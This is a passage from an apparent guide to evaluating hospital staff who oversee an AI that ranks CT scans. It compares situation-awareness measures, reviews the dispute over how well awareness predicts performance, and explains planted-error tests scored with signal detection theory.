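The method gives two response times. The time the controller takes to answer the phone measures workload, since a busy controller lets it ring. The time from the question to the correct answer measures awareness. The ringing phone serves as a ready prompt. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes the same principle as an alert that a question is waiting, which the operator accepts when the workload is low. Without the prompt, a slow answer could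 just mean that the controller was busy with something else.

Suppose the CT overseer picks up after 4 seconds and then takes 15 to say which of two scans has waited longer. She wasn't busy, but she had to search for the answer. If she picks up after 25 seconds and answers in 3, she was busy but still knew the list well. The two times don't perfectly separate workload from awareness, because workload also affects how fast people answer once they have picked up, as Jeannot and colleagues point out.

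If the overseer accepts questions only when things are calm, the assessor won't learn what she knew at the busiest moments, when she is most likely to lose track. The assessor should therefore record how long the overseer took to accept each prompt and what was happening at the time, and include prompts she never accepted in the results.

Because the display stays visible, accuracy is less informative than it is in a freeze probe. Anyone who can read the screen can find a patient's age eventually, so at Level 1 nearly all the information is in the response time. Accuracy matters more at Level 3, since no screen shows how the system will rank the next child's scan. The assessor still can't ignore accuracy at Level 1. If only the times of correct answers count, an overseer who answers in 3 seconds but gets four of ten questions wrong will look better than one who answers all ten correctly in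 6 seconds each.

Any question may also draw the operator's attention to something she had missed. If the assessor asks, "Which has waited longer, the child's scan or the one above it?", she may well move the child's scan up. The assessor then can't credit her with noticing the scan on her own.

Several variants change who writes the questions or what stays on the screen. In a simulation where people can intervene, scripted questions easily become irrelevant, since the overseer may already have dealt with the scan that the question at 40 minutes was about. Jeannot and colleagues therefore proposed an online version called SASHA, in which an expert watches the operator's screen, makes up questions as events unfold and rates how important each one is. The expert also rates each response time as acceptable, too long or too short, since a very quick answer may be a lucky guess. Because no two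 people get the same test, their results are hard to compare. The US Federal Aviation Administration's SAVANT keeps the simulation running but hides only the data that the question is about. It combines the memory test of SAGAT with the continuity of SPAM, although the controllers who tried it found it disruptive to enter answers on a separate screen.

### Adding confidence to each answer

Neither accuracy nor speed shows whether an overseer would have checked before acting on a mistaken belief. Barry McGuinness's Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), developed for military command and control, addresses this by measuring confidence. According to Salmon and colleagues, participants judge statements about the current situation as true or false while they work, and rate their confidence in each answer from very low to very high. The assessor can then compare actual awareness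 with perceived awareness.

For the CT overseer, a statement might be "All the scans in the bottom ten are of adults." Suppose she and a colleague each judge 20 such statements and get 15 right. She has low confidence in her five wrong answers, while he is very confident in all 20 of his. His confident mistakes are more worrying, as they would be in a knowledge test, but they concern what is currently on the list, so a quick look would often correct them.

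The statements should be a balanced mix of true and false, and the assessor should score the two kinds separately. Suppose there are ten of each, and one overseer accepts nine of the true statements and six of the false ones, while another accepts six of the true and three of the false. Both get 13 answers right. But the first tends to agree with whatever she reads, which is a worrying habit in someone who supervises an automated ranking, and an assessor who looked only at the totals would miss it.

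Guessing inflates scores on true-or-false statements, so QUASA needs more questions than a method with open answers. Its confidence ratings help to identify guesses if people rate their confidence honestly, but an overseer whose job depends on the result may not want to admit that she is guessing.

### Awareness of an AI teammate

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used freeze probes in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* to test whether explanations help people follow what an AI system is doing. In the video game Minecraft, a person and a computer-controlled robot worked together on a house of 89 parts. The robot gathered materials and made some of the components, but only the person could build.

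In the first experiment, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One showed only the two players' views of the game. Another added a short phrase about the robot's current action, such as "Chop Birch Wood". The third added a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions under which the robot chooses each action, with the active branch highlighted. Every two minutes the recording stopped, and the participants answered three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness.

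Level 1 questions covered facts such as how much wood was in the chest. At Level 2, participants judged statements about how the robot was currently making decisions, for example whether it took into account that the human was crafting. Level 3 tested both kinds of projection that an overseer needs by asking participants what the robot would do next and what would have to be true for it to start mining stone.

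The explanations made no significant difference at Level 1, presumably because people could already see the game. At Level 2, participants did better with the short phrase than with no explanation, and better still with the decision tree. At Level 3, only the decision tree significantly improved on no explanation. A pooled score would have obscured that the phrase helped people understand the robot (Level 2) but did not detectably help them predict what it would do (Level 3).

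The experiment departed from Endsley's instructions by halting at fixed intervals, which participants could have prepared for, and by having them watch instead of play. Scores at different levels aren't directly comparable, because the Level 2 questions were true-or-false while most of the others had up to four options. Comparisons between the three kinds of explanation at the same level are safer. Participants could say which facts the robot used after seeing a diagram of exactly those facts, which is unsurprising.

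A second experiment tested whether the explanations improved the work itself. Another 30 people, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house with the robot under the same three conditions. Paleja and colleagues measured how long each team took. They divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices based on how fast each had built the house alone.

Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with either the decision tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longer still when the screen showed the robot's estimates of what they were doing as well as its decision rules. The decision tree had produced the best awareness scores in the first experiment, but it didn't speed up either group.

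Paleja and colleagues think the explanations took more attention than they were worth to experts, who could already anticipate a robot designed to be cooperative. That is plausible, but a standard workload questionnaire showed no significant differences between the explanations. The analysis pooled novices and experts, so it may have missed differences between them. Participants also rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent than the one without explanations, so their impressions were a poor guide to how useful it was.

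To avoid disturbing the teamwork, Paleja and colleagues didn't probe anyone's awareness in the second experiment. They assumed that the explanations would have the same effects as in the first, so the result doesn't establish that better awareness harms experts. Nobody knows whether the experts read the decision tree. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them after seeing a split in the solo building times. Still, the result is a good reason for the hospital to be careful with a new explanation panel. The hospital should time overseers at their real task as well as probe their awareness, and look at experienced and new staff separately.

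### When there is no moment to halt

Evaluators can't pause some oversight to ask questions, because it is live and patients are waiting. Green and colleagues suggest adding exercises of less than a day, with a more controlled scenario and planned pauses, to a longer field test. Endsley mentions questioning one pilot in flight while another takes the controls, though only with extreme caution. A hospital could similarly have a second overseer take over the list for two minutes while the first answers questions.

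Other oversight isn't live. Suppose the CT overseer also checks the log of last week's rankings for errors every Monday. The records don't change while she reads, and the patients have already left the queue. She still needs to be aware of what has gone wrong in this batch and whether it is likely to continue. But halting the task at a random minute would be of little use, because slow and fast readers would be at different places in the log.

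The most direct substitute for interrupting the events is to interrupt the review of the log. The assessor covers the log after a random number of records and asks questions at the same three levels.

- Level 1: Have any of the records so far concerned children?
- Level 2: Do the low-ranked bleeds have anything in common, such as the same scanner?
- Level 3: If the cause is still there, which of this week's scans will it affect?

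This adaptation of SAGAT is untested, and the assessor should check that the interruptions don't make her read more carefully than usual. If she normally works with a search function and her own notes, it makes more sense to leave everything open and time her answers, as in SPAM. That job depends on finding the pattern quickly, so blanking her notes would test her memory unnecessarily.

An assessor can also recreate a live situation by replaying the log at its original speed and halting the replay. Researchers have done this with video from a nuclear control room, which they showed to people who hadn't been there. Endsley reports this in Garland and Endsley, and cautions that nobody knows how much the awareness of people who only watch differs from that of people doing the task. It is therefore doubtful that replay can stand in for a night shift on which the overseer can move scans. This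 is less of a problem for someone whose real job is to review past events, although replay forces her to see records in an order and at a pace she wouldn't choose.

Green and colleagues propose a way to measure awareness without asking test questions. Soldiers routinely report facts that their commanders have requested, known as essential elements of information. If the testers know the truth, they can score what share of the facts a soldier reported, how many of the reports were accurate and how long they took. The proposal is preliminary and needs validation, but it would suit the Monday review well. Suppose the log contains ten facts that belong in the weekly report, and the overseer mentions seven of them, six correctly. Her coverage is 70 per cent and her accuracy is about 86 per cent. The three omissions don't prove that she missed those facts, since she may have noticed them and thought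 them too minor to mention. The hospital can reduce this problem by specifying in advance what the report must cover.

Physiological measures would interrupt the work even less. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied two of them while people performed a complex task and monitored automation. The brain's electrical activity was recorded in 29 participants and its blood supply was tracked with near-infrared light in 24, with 18 people undergoing both. If such recordings prove valid, they could show when an overseer's awareness is dropping, but not which scan she has overlooked. An assessor would still have to question her to find out what to teach her.

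## How well each awareness measure works

Before the hospital relies on probes or sensors, it should find out how well and how consistently they measure awareness. The broadest survey of the evidence is *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a meta-review (a review of reviews) in the journal *Human Factors*. It covers 14 systematic reviews, which together include at least 477 studies, and identifies 38 tools of four kinds: self-ratings, observers' ratings based on behaviour, questions with checkable answers, and sensor recordings of signals such as eye movements.

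Despite the number of studies, little evidence supports most of the tools. The most common evidence is that one tool's scores agree with another's, which proves little unless the other tool is known to work. Only four of the 14 reviews reported assessing the quality of the studies they included.

### Self-ratings

The best-known self-rating is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). After the task, people rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much they could supply, and how well they understood it. In the short version, the score is understanding − (demand − supply).

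Suppose the CT overseer works two night shifts and rates both her understanding and her supply of attention at 5 out of 7 each time. On the quiet night she rates the demand on her attention at 2, which gives a score of 8. On the busy night she rates it at 6, which gives a score of 4. Her score has halved, although she may have known just as much about the list on both nights.

Self-ratings are popular because they cost almost nothing, don't interrupt the work and suit almost any job. But they mostly don't reflect what people know. All the validity evidence for them in the meta-review comes from a 2020 review in which Endsley compared self-ratings with SAGAT and SPAM. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Other scales gave similarly mixed results. The main exception was a scale for uneventful tasks, which correlated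 with SAGAT in the one study that used it, a train-driving simulation.

Endsley devised SAGAT, so she has an interest in this comparison, and a lack of correlation doesn't by itself show which measure is inaccurate. But there are independent reasons to doubt the self-ratings, the most basic being that people can't report what they failed to notice. An overseer who never saw the child's scan doesn't know she missed it, and may sincerely rate her understanding at 7.

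People also use different criteria to rate their own awareness. *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) describes an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes in which about half the participants judged their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had overlooked. Two overseers with the same understanding could therefore give different ratings without either being careless.

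Confidence seems to strongly influence SART ratings. One study compared SART with QUASA, the true-or-false method that records how sure people are of each answer. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident in their QUASA answers but got fewer of them right. The outcome of the task can also affect SART ratings, as it affects other reports people give afterwards.

SART scores also rise with scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Some correlation is unsurprising, because two of SART's three ratings are about attention and effort more than knowledge. It is more surprising that the correlation is positive, since a higher demand rating lowers the SART score. Perhaps people who find a task hard also report giving it more attention.

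As with tests of knowledge, self-ratings are still worth collecting because comparing them with the scored answers can expose overconfidence. Pina and colleagues warn that overconfidence in one's awareness may do as much harm as errors in that awareness. Even for this purpose, the hospital would have to establish that the ratings are stable, because none of the 14 reviews reported evidence on SART's reliability.

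### Observer ratings

An observer, usually a trained expert, can watch someone work and rate her behaviour on a fixed list of items. The Situation Awareness Behavioral Rating System (SABARS), which researchers have used with soldiers and police, covers only awareness. In hospitals, awareness is more often one category in a broader rating of skills such as teamwork and communication, as in NOTSS for surgeons and ANTS for anaesthetists.

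The observer can know the true state of the list, which is an advantage over the person doing the task, but can't see what that person knows. Suppose two overseers both sit still for ten minutes. One has just checked every low-ranked scan and found nothing wrong, while the other is thinking about something unrelated. An observer might well give them the same rating.

The evidence for SABARS is a positive correlation with SAGAT among 14 infantry participants. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study is a poor guide to how strong the correlation really is. The medical tools have had more testing. NOTSS and ANTS seem to cover the important aspects of awareness, but findings are inconsistent on whether such ratings predict results. In one study, surgical staff with better NOTECHS ratings made fewer errors. Other studies only compared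 a rating tool with a similar one, and two tools that rely on the same visible behaviour can agree even when both are wrong about what the surgeon knew.

Observers also agree less about awareness than about other skills. Raters using NOTSS agreed well in some categories but poorly on awareness, and raters using ANTS agreed least on awareness. This makes sense because an observer can hear whether a surgeon gives clear instructions but has to guess whether she has noticed the bleeding. The hospital could give its observer more evidence by asking the overseer to think aloud, but Pina and colleagues point out that this can interfere with the work and that the result depends on how well the person puts thoughts into words.

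Observer ratings are more useful for teams, whose members have to talk to each other, than for someone who works alone and in silence. They are also practical when an assessor has a recording of a shift but can't question the people in it.

### Eye tracking and brain recordings

Sensor-based measures don't depend on self-report or an observer's judgement. The most common sensor is the eye tracker, which records where someone looks and for how long. In driving studies, distracted drivers looked at the important parts of the scene less often, but for longer each time.

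Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, reviewed 25 studies that used both a sensor and a direct measure such as SAGAT or SART. They found that awareness scores correlated with eye movements under conscious control, such as how often and how long people looked at something. They found no such correlation for blinking or pupil size, though a later review of driving studies did find a link with pupil size. Results for heart measures were mixed.

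The eye-tracking evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, ten of the studies used SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four of those found a significant correlation between awareness scores and at least one eye measure. A study that tries several eye measures has several chances to find one that correlates. But where eye movements didn't correlate with awareness scores, they still tended to correlate with performance, and more strongly than the awareness scores did. So the hospital may learn something useful from eye tracking about how its overseers work, even if it isn't a good measure of awareness.

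The main limitation of eye tracking is that people can look at something without understanding it. In a 2007 simulator study, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked airline pilots' eyes during difficult autopilot events. The pilots often failed to notice when the autopilot changed mode. At other times they looked at the mode display but didn't process it deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do. An eye tracker could show that the CT overseer looked at "age 6", but not that she connected it with the limits of the validation. It can also miss things she knows, because people see things at the edge of their vision and learn a lot by listening.

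Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) might reveal more about comprehension and projection. Only three studies in Zhang and colleagues' review used EEG. All three found that it correlated with probe scores, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested whether a combination of sensors could predict all three levels of awareness. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) In a simulation, 31 people, seven of whom had flown an aircraft, watched dials, answered radio calls, managed fuel and took over from the autopilot when it failed. Sensors recorded their brain activity in two ways, along with their eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. The simulation halted twelve times, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six per level, drawn from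 a set of 91.

The researchers built statistical models from 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the awareness scores in the remaining 20 per cent. They measured accuracy with Q², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For the basic model, Q² was 0.14 for perception, 0.00 for comprehension, 0.26 for projection and 0.36 for the total score. Combining a separate prediction from each sensor raised these figures to 0.21, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.41. EEG and eye tracking were the most useful sensors, and with those two alone Q² for the total score was 0.48. When the researchers randomly reassigned the awareness scores to different trials, the basic model did worse than guessing the average, so the sensor signals seem to contain some information about awareness.

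Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be useful for intervening during real operations. The test was also easier than hospital use would be, because data from every participant appeared in both the part used to build the model and the part used to test it. The model may therefore have learned to recognise individuals and their usual scores. Shuffling the scores wouldn't rule this out, since it also breaks the link between each person and their usual score. Each score was also an average over three successive trials, so a test score could share trials with scores used to build the model. The model might do much worse with a new overseer, for whom it would have no earlier scores.

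### Sensitivity, intrusiveness and reliability of probes

Probes have the most evidence behind them, mainly because researchers have tested SAGAT so often. Much of that evidence concerns sensitivity, meaning whether a measure detects a difference that theory predicts. For instance, if experienced overseers should know more about the list than trainees, a sensitive measure will show that difference.

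Endsley's 2021 review found that SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies. Many of these studies departed from the method by asking questions only at the end, halting the task only once or twice, or combining all the answers into one score. SAGAT detected the difference in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64 per cent of studies. Far fewer studies have tested the other probes. SACRI detected the difference in three of four studies, and QUASA in four of six.

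These percentages are probably too high. According to *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), Endsley counted a study as a success if at least one of its results was significant. Even if a new display makes no difference to awareness, a study that runs one test at the usual threshold has a 5 per cent chance of a significant result. If it tests the three levels separately, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14 per cent, and with ten separate questions it is about 40 per cent (assuming the tests are independent). Using SAGAT as intended means analysing the answers by level or by question, so those 64 studies had more chances to succeed. This could account for part of the rise from 85.5 to 94 per cent.

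Studies that found no difference are also less likely to be published. Still, false positives alone would hardly produce a figure near 94 per cent, so SAGAT clearly detects something. In these studies it mostly detects differences between groups or conditions, so the figures are weaker evidence that it can be used to assess an individual overseer.

**Intrusiveness.** The studies in Endsley's review suggest that asking questions while a simulation runs (SPAM) causes more trouble than halting it to ask them (SAGAT). Six of the 15 studies that checked SPAM found that it harmed performance or increased workload, while none of the 11 that checked SAGAT found such an effect. This may be because a person answering a real-time probe has to do the task at the same time, whereas the task doesn't get any worse during a halt.

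Finding no detectable harm from SAGAT in 11 studies doesn't show that it never causes any. If it did so in one study out of five, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of seeing none in 11. Small studies can also miss a real effect, and Bakdash and colleagues criticise the review for treating non-significant results as if they showed no effect. Other reviews disagree about which method disrupts people more, partly because they define disruption differently. Participants have complained about the halts even where their performance didn't suffer.

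None of this resolves Sarter and Woods's older objection that the questions may change what a person is aware of. If a question prompts the overseer to look for children's scans, her performance might improve, and a study that tested only whether questions harm performance would miss the effect.

**Reliability.** There is little evidence that probes give consistent scores. One review of five SAGAT studies found such evidence in only two, and it was favourable but of low quality. A study of nursing students reported a Cronbach's alpha between 0.37 and 0.72. Alpha indicates how closely answers to different questions go together, and 0.70 is a common minimum. The reviews reported no reliability evidence for SPAM or the variants of SAGAT.

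A low alpha matters less here than it would for a vocabulary test. Knowing how many scans are waiting has little to do with knowing whether one of them is a child's, so an assessor shouldn't expect all the answers to correlate. But if the hospital adds the answers into a score for one person, that score needs to be stable, and asking more questions helps. If six questions give a reliability of 0.50, twelve of the same quality should give about 0.67. The meta-review recommends 10 to 15 questions per halt, more than the six in the CT example.

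The table compares the methods on what an assessor is likely to care about.

| Method | Validity as a measure of awareness | Reliability | Intrusiveness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings (SART) | Weak. Scores mostly reflect confidence and workload | No evidence for SART, favourable results for two lesser-known scales | Very low, since people answer after the task | Very low |
| Observer ratings (SABARS, NOTSS) | Mixed. They rate relevant behaviour but don't consistently predict results | Varies by tool, and often lowest for awareness | Low | An expert's time and training |
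| Freeze probes (SAGAT) | The strongest evidence, though its size is in dispute | Little evidence, and inconsistent | Halts the task, but 11 studies found no harm to performance or workload | High: a task analysis, new questions for each job, and usually a simulator |
| Real-time probes (SPAM) | Moderate. Scores partly reflect workload | No evidence | Harm in 6 of 15 studies | High: a task analysis and new questions, but no need to halt |
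| Eye tracking | Some evidence, for perception only | No figures, and less dependable outside the laboratory | Low, though awkward for people with glasses | Equipment, calibration and analysis |
| EEG | Promising, but from very few studies | No evidence | People must wear electrodes and keep fairly still | Equipment, preparation and analysis |

*Measuring Situation Awareness* calls SAGAT the current gold standard, which is reasonable given the evidence, with two qualifications. The validity evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, although those summarise more than 200 studies by many different researchers. Researchers also often judge other tools by whether they agree with SAGAT or the three-level model behind it, so a tool that measured something else of value, such as how well an overseer searches, would look worse than it is.

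### The dispute over prediction

The hospital cares about awareness mainly because it expects aware overseers to do the job better. Endsley's 2021 review supports that expectation. It found average correlations between awareness and performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Bakdash and colleagues object to how Endsley reached these figures. (Their critique has an earlier date than her review because the review was already online.) Most papers reported several correlations between awareness and performance. Endsley gave a paper 1 point if at least one of them was significant, half a point if the best result was marginal, and 0 if none was even marginal. A paper with one significant correlation out of ten thus scored the same as a paper with ten out of ten. Her average correlations included only the significant and marginal ones.

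The first step makes most papers look successful. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people has a 41 per cent chance of detecting it, but the chance that at least one of three tests detects it is 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79 per cent.

The second step raises the average because it drops every correlation that isn't at least marginally significant. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as marginal in the test Endsley used, and about 0.34 to be significant. Even if the true correlation were 0.10, every correlation kept from a study of this size would be at least about 0.27.

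To see how much this mattered, Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and used all 241 correlations that those papers reported in detail. The average was 0.29, compared with 0.46 when they averaged Endsley's figures for the different methods. More than half of the 241 correlations were not statistically significant. Plausible values for an individual correlation ranged widely, from −0.19 to 0.66.

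Endsley's reason for filtering was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, and she is right. There is no reason to expect an overseer's knowledge of how many scans are waiting to predict how quickly she restarts a stalled analysis, and an average over every possible pairing will include many such mismatches. But Endsley identified the relevant pairings by checking which ones were significant, which is circular. A researcher has to choose them before seeing the results. Bakdash and colleagues are therefore right about the method, but Endsley's point is still a good reason to think that well-chosen questions could predict performance better than 0.29.

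The figure of 0.29 may also be too high. Bakdash and colleagues counted another 139 correlations, in 14 papers, that researchers had tested but not reported in detail, usually because they weren't significant. And in ten of the papers, researchers had treated repeated measurements of the same people as if each came from a different person, which makes the results hard to interpret.

A larger analysis by Bakdash et al. (2021) reached much the same conclusion. They collected 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They conclude that improving awareness may not meaningfully improve performance, and that the major theories of situation awareness may need revision.

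The newest meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and describes the association between awareness and performance as moderately positive. This sounds more favourable than Bakdash's description of a 0.26 correlation as weak, but the disagreement may be mostly about wording, since researchers conventionally call a correlation of about 0.3 medium.

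Some of the weakness in the correlation between awareness and performance could come from the tests. Unreliable measures lower a correlation because the chance errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the awareness score has a reliability of 0.5 and the performance score 0.8 (illustrative values), an observed correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a true one of 0.26 / √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.41. This correction is useful to a theorist who wants to know how important awareness is, but not to a hospital that has to judge people by their observed scores.

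The wide range matters more to the hospital than the average. One review found that SAGAT scores didn't significantly predict performance in sport, perhaps because physical ability matters so much there. Overseeing a list of scans doesn't require physical ability, so awareness might matter more, but the hospital can't get the right figure from a meta-analysis. It would have to give its own overseers both an awareness test and a performance test and see how closely the results agree.

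### What a correlation means for one overseer

Suppose the hospital does this and finds a correlation of 0.3. An overseer who scores in the upper half on awareness then has about a 60 per cent chance of also being in the upper half on performance, compared with 50 per cent if the hospital knew nothing about her awareness.

The calculation assumes that both scores follow a bell curve and are linearly related. The chance is then ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.3, this is 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or about 0.60. The same formula shows how much the dispute over prediction matters for an individual.

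| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Chance that someone in the upper half on awareness is in the upper half on performance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Low end of the range in Bakdash | 45% |
| 0.26 | Average in Bakdash | 58% |
| 0.30 | Illustrative | 60% |
| 0.46 | Average of Endsley's figures | 65% |
| 0.60 | High end of the range in Bakdash | 70% |

Even if Endsley's average were right, it would raise the chance only from 58 to 65 per cent, which is still too low to justify giving somebody a job or taking it away.

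Suppose awareness scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, and the hospital tests 100 people and appoints the 50 with the highest scores. About 30 of those 50 will be in the upper half on performance and 20 in the lower half. About 20 of the people it turns down would also have been in the upper half. The hospital therefore makes about 40 mistakes out of 100, compared with about 50 if it chose at random.

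Extreme scores are somewhat more informative. Only about 29 per cent of people in the lowest tenth on awareness will be in the upper half on performance. A very low score is therefore a good reason to find out what went wrong, for instance whether the person misunderstood the questions or lost track of the list, but it does not prove that the person will perform poorly.

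## Testing whether overseers catch and correct errors

Awareness and knowledge scores are not enough to show how well an overseer will do her job, so the hospital has to watch overseers deal with actual errors. The EU's data protection supervisor warns that including a person in a decision is unlikely by itself to prevent a system from producing wrong or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

Errors that an overseer misses in ordinary use are hard to count, because someone has to find them first. Assessors therefore plant errors among a system's outputs, so that they know the right response to each one.

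### Building a planted-error test

The hospital could build the test as follows.

1. Choose the kinds of error. The requirements list supplies most of them, such as a bleed with a low rank, a child's scan, a scan with contrast, or a stalled analysis. Leave out any error that the display gives the overseer no way of detecting.
2. Write down the right response to each one before the test. This is less obvious than it sounds. A child's scan near the bottom of the list may turn out to have no bleed, so its rank was right by luck. The overseer should still get credit for moving it, because she had no good reason to rely on the rank. An "error" here is therefore any rank that calls for intervention, given the information available to her.
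3. Set the frequency. If 1 per cent of the ranks are wrong in service, a test with 40 errors at that rate needs 4,000 scans. At ten new scans an hour (both numbers are illustrative), that would take 400 hours. Most tests have to make errors more common than they really are.
4. Mix the errors with correct outputs, some of which should look suspicious. One might be the low-ranked scan of a man who fell downstairs but has no bleed. Without such cases, an overseer who moves up everyone with a fall in the referral note would get a perfect score. Planted scans also mustn't share an accidental clue, such as an old date.
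5. Record whether she detected each error, what she did, how long she took and how good the correction was.
6. Afterwards, go through the errors she missed with her. Gaube and colleagues list three preconditions for successful monitoring that can guide this conversation: the relevant information was available, she noticed it, and she interpreted it correctly.

The records for three planted errors might look like this.

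| Planted error | Detected? | Response | Time | Quality of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's scan ranked 30th | Yes | Moves it to 2nd | 4 minutes | Good |
| Man with a bleed ranked 25th | Yes | Moves it to 18th | 12 minutes | Poor, since he will still wait almost two hours |
| Analysis stalled | No | None | – | – |

A test that counted only detections would give the first two rows the same score. The assessor can score a correction by how far the corrected value is from the right one, which here is the difference in waiting time. The assessor should also set a time limit for each kind of error in advance, because finding a bleed after three hours is little better than missing it.

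### Separating discrimination from willingness to object

The share of errors an overseer catches is a poor measure of skill on its own. Someone who overrides 80 per cent of all outputs at random will catch about 80 per cent of the errors. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to deal with this problem. The theory describes decisions based on uncertain evidence, and it separates how well people detect errors from how readily they report one when they see some evidence for it. They call the first of these sensitivity and the second response bias. ("Discrimination" is a clearer name for the first, because "sensitivity" can also describe a test.)

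In the theory's basic version, every output gives the overseer some evidence that it is wrong. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another, with a higher mean, for wrong outputs, and the two curves overlap. The overseer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), which applies the model to people working with a decision aid, defines discrimination as the distance between the means of the two curves, in standard deviations.

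The assessor can't see the curves but can estimate them from two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs that she overrides. The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Then

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

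A d′ of 0 means the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold c is 0 when she misses errors at the same rate as she overrides correct outputs. It is positive if she is reluctant to object and negative if she objects readily.

Suppose two overseers each check 200 outputs, including 40 planted errors (illustrative results).

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 32 of 40 (80%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
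| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 32 of 160 (20%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| Right decisions in total | 160 of 200 (80%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| d′ | 0.84 − (−0.84) ≈ 1.68 | 0 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.64 |
| c | 0 | 0.82 |

Overseers A and B tell wrong outputs from correct ones almost equally well, but they differ in how much evidence they require before they object. As a result, A looks much better when scored on errors caught, and B looks better when scored on total correct decisions.

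More training in recognizing bleeds probably wouldn't bring B up to 32 catches. He may instead need to hear how much harm a missed bleed does, or that nobody will blame him for an unnecessary re-ranking.

If an overseer catches all 40 errors, *z*(1) is infinite, so assessors commonly add half a case to the count and one to the total, which gives 40.5/41. The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. That may be false, because errors range from blatant to subtle, while correct outputs could be more alike. If the widths differ, d′ depends partly on the threshold, and A and B may be less similar than they seem. To check, the assessor can have overseers rate how sure they are that each output is wrong, then calculate both rates at several levels of confidence.

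### The same overseers when errors are rare

In the test, one output in five was wrong. If both overseers behave the same way in actual use, where 1 per cent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, their results will be very different from those in the test.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden, out of 9,900 | 1,980 | 495 |
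| Share of overrides that were right | 3.9% | 9.2% |

Half of A's overrides during the test were right. In service, about 96 per cent of her overrides are unnecessary, although her skill hasn't changed. Her colleagues may start to ignore her re-rankings, and then even the correct ones won't protect anyone.

Which overseer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A catches 30 more errors than B but makes 1,485 more false overrides, or 49.5 for each additional error caught. If missing a bleed does more harm than about 50 unnecessary re-rankings, the hospital should prefer A. A missed bleed may well be that harmful, though each re-ranking also pushes other patients back.

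The theory gives a formula for the best threshold. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong and correct decisions cost nothing, then the expected cost is lowest when

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false override / cost of a miss) ]

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false override, the best threshold for someone with A's discrimination is about 0.41 in service, midway between A's and B's thresholds. In the test, where errors are common, the best threshold is about −1.50, at which an overseer would object to almost everything.

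### Ways the test can mislead

Because the best threshold changes with the error rate, the test can overstate how many errors an overseer will catch in service. By the formula, A's threshold should rise by about 1.9 when errors fall from 20 to 1 per cent, whatever the costs. People may well adjust less than that, but even if A's threshold rose by only half as much, she would catch 46 of the 100 errors instead of 80. The hospital could therefore use a short test with many errors to estimate d′ and a long test with few errors to see where she sets her threshold. The long test will contain too few errors to reveal much about one person, but the hospital can pool the results of several overseers.

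Planted errors may also be too obvious. To find realistic ones, the hospital could compare past rankings with the radiologists' final reports, which exist for every scan. This would reveal misranked bleeds that no overseer caught, though not bleeds that the radiologists also missed. The hospital's incident reports are the simplest source of realistic errors, but a worse one, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed.

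People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. An overseer who expects planted errors will open scans that she would normally leave alone. With the staff's general consent, the hospital could plant a few errors in ordinary shifts without announcing when, and have a colleague remove them before they delay a real patient. However, an overseer who sees something odd may then assume it is only a test. Comparing her ordinary overrides with the final reports avoids this risk, but takes longer.

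A short test can also end before vigilance fades, so the assessor can make the test as long as a real shift and score its parts separately. Suppose A's results came from a long shift. The first two rows below add up to her totals, and the third shows an alternative second half with the same number of catches.

| | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | d′ | c |
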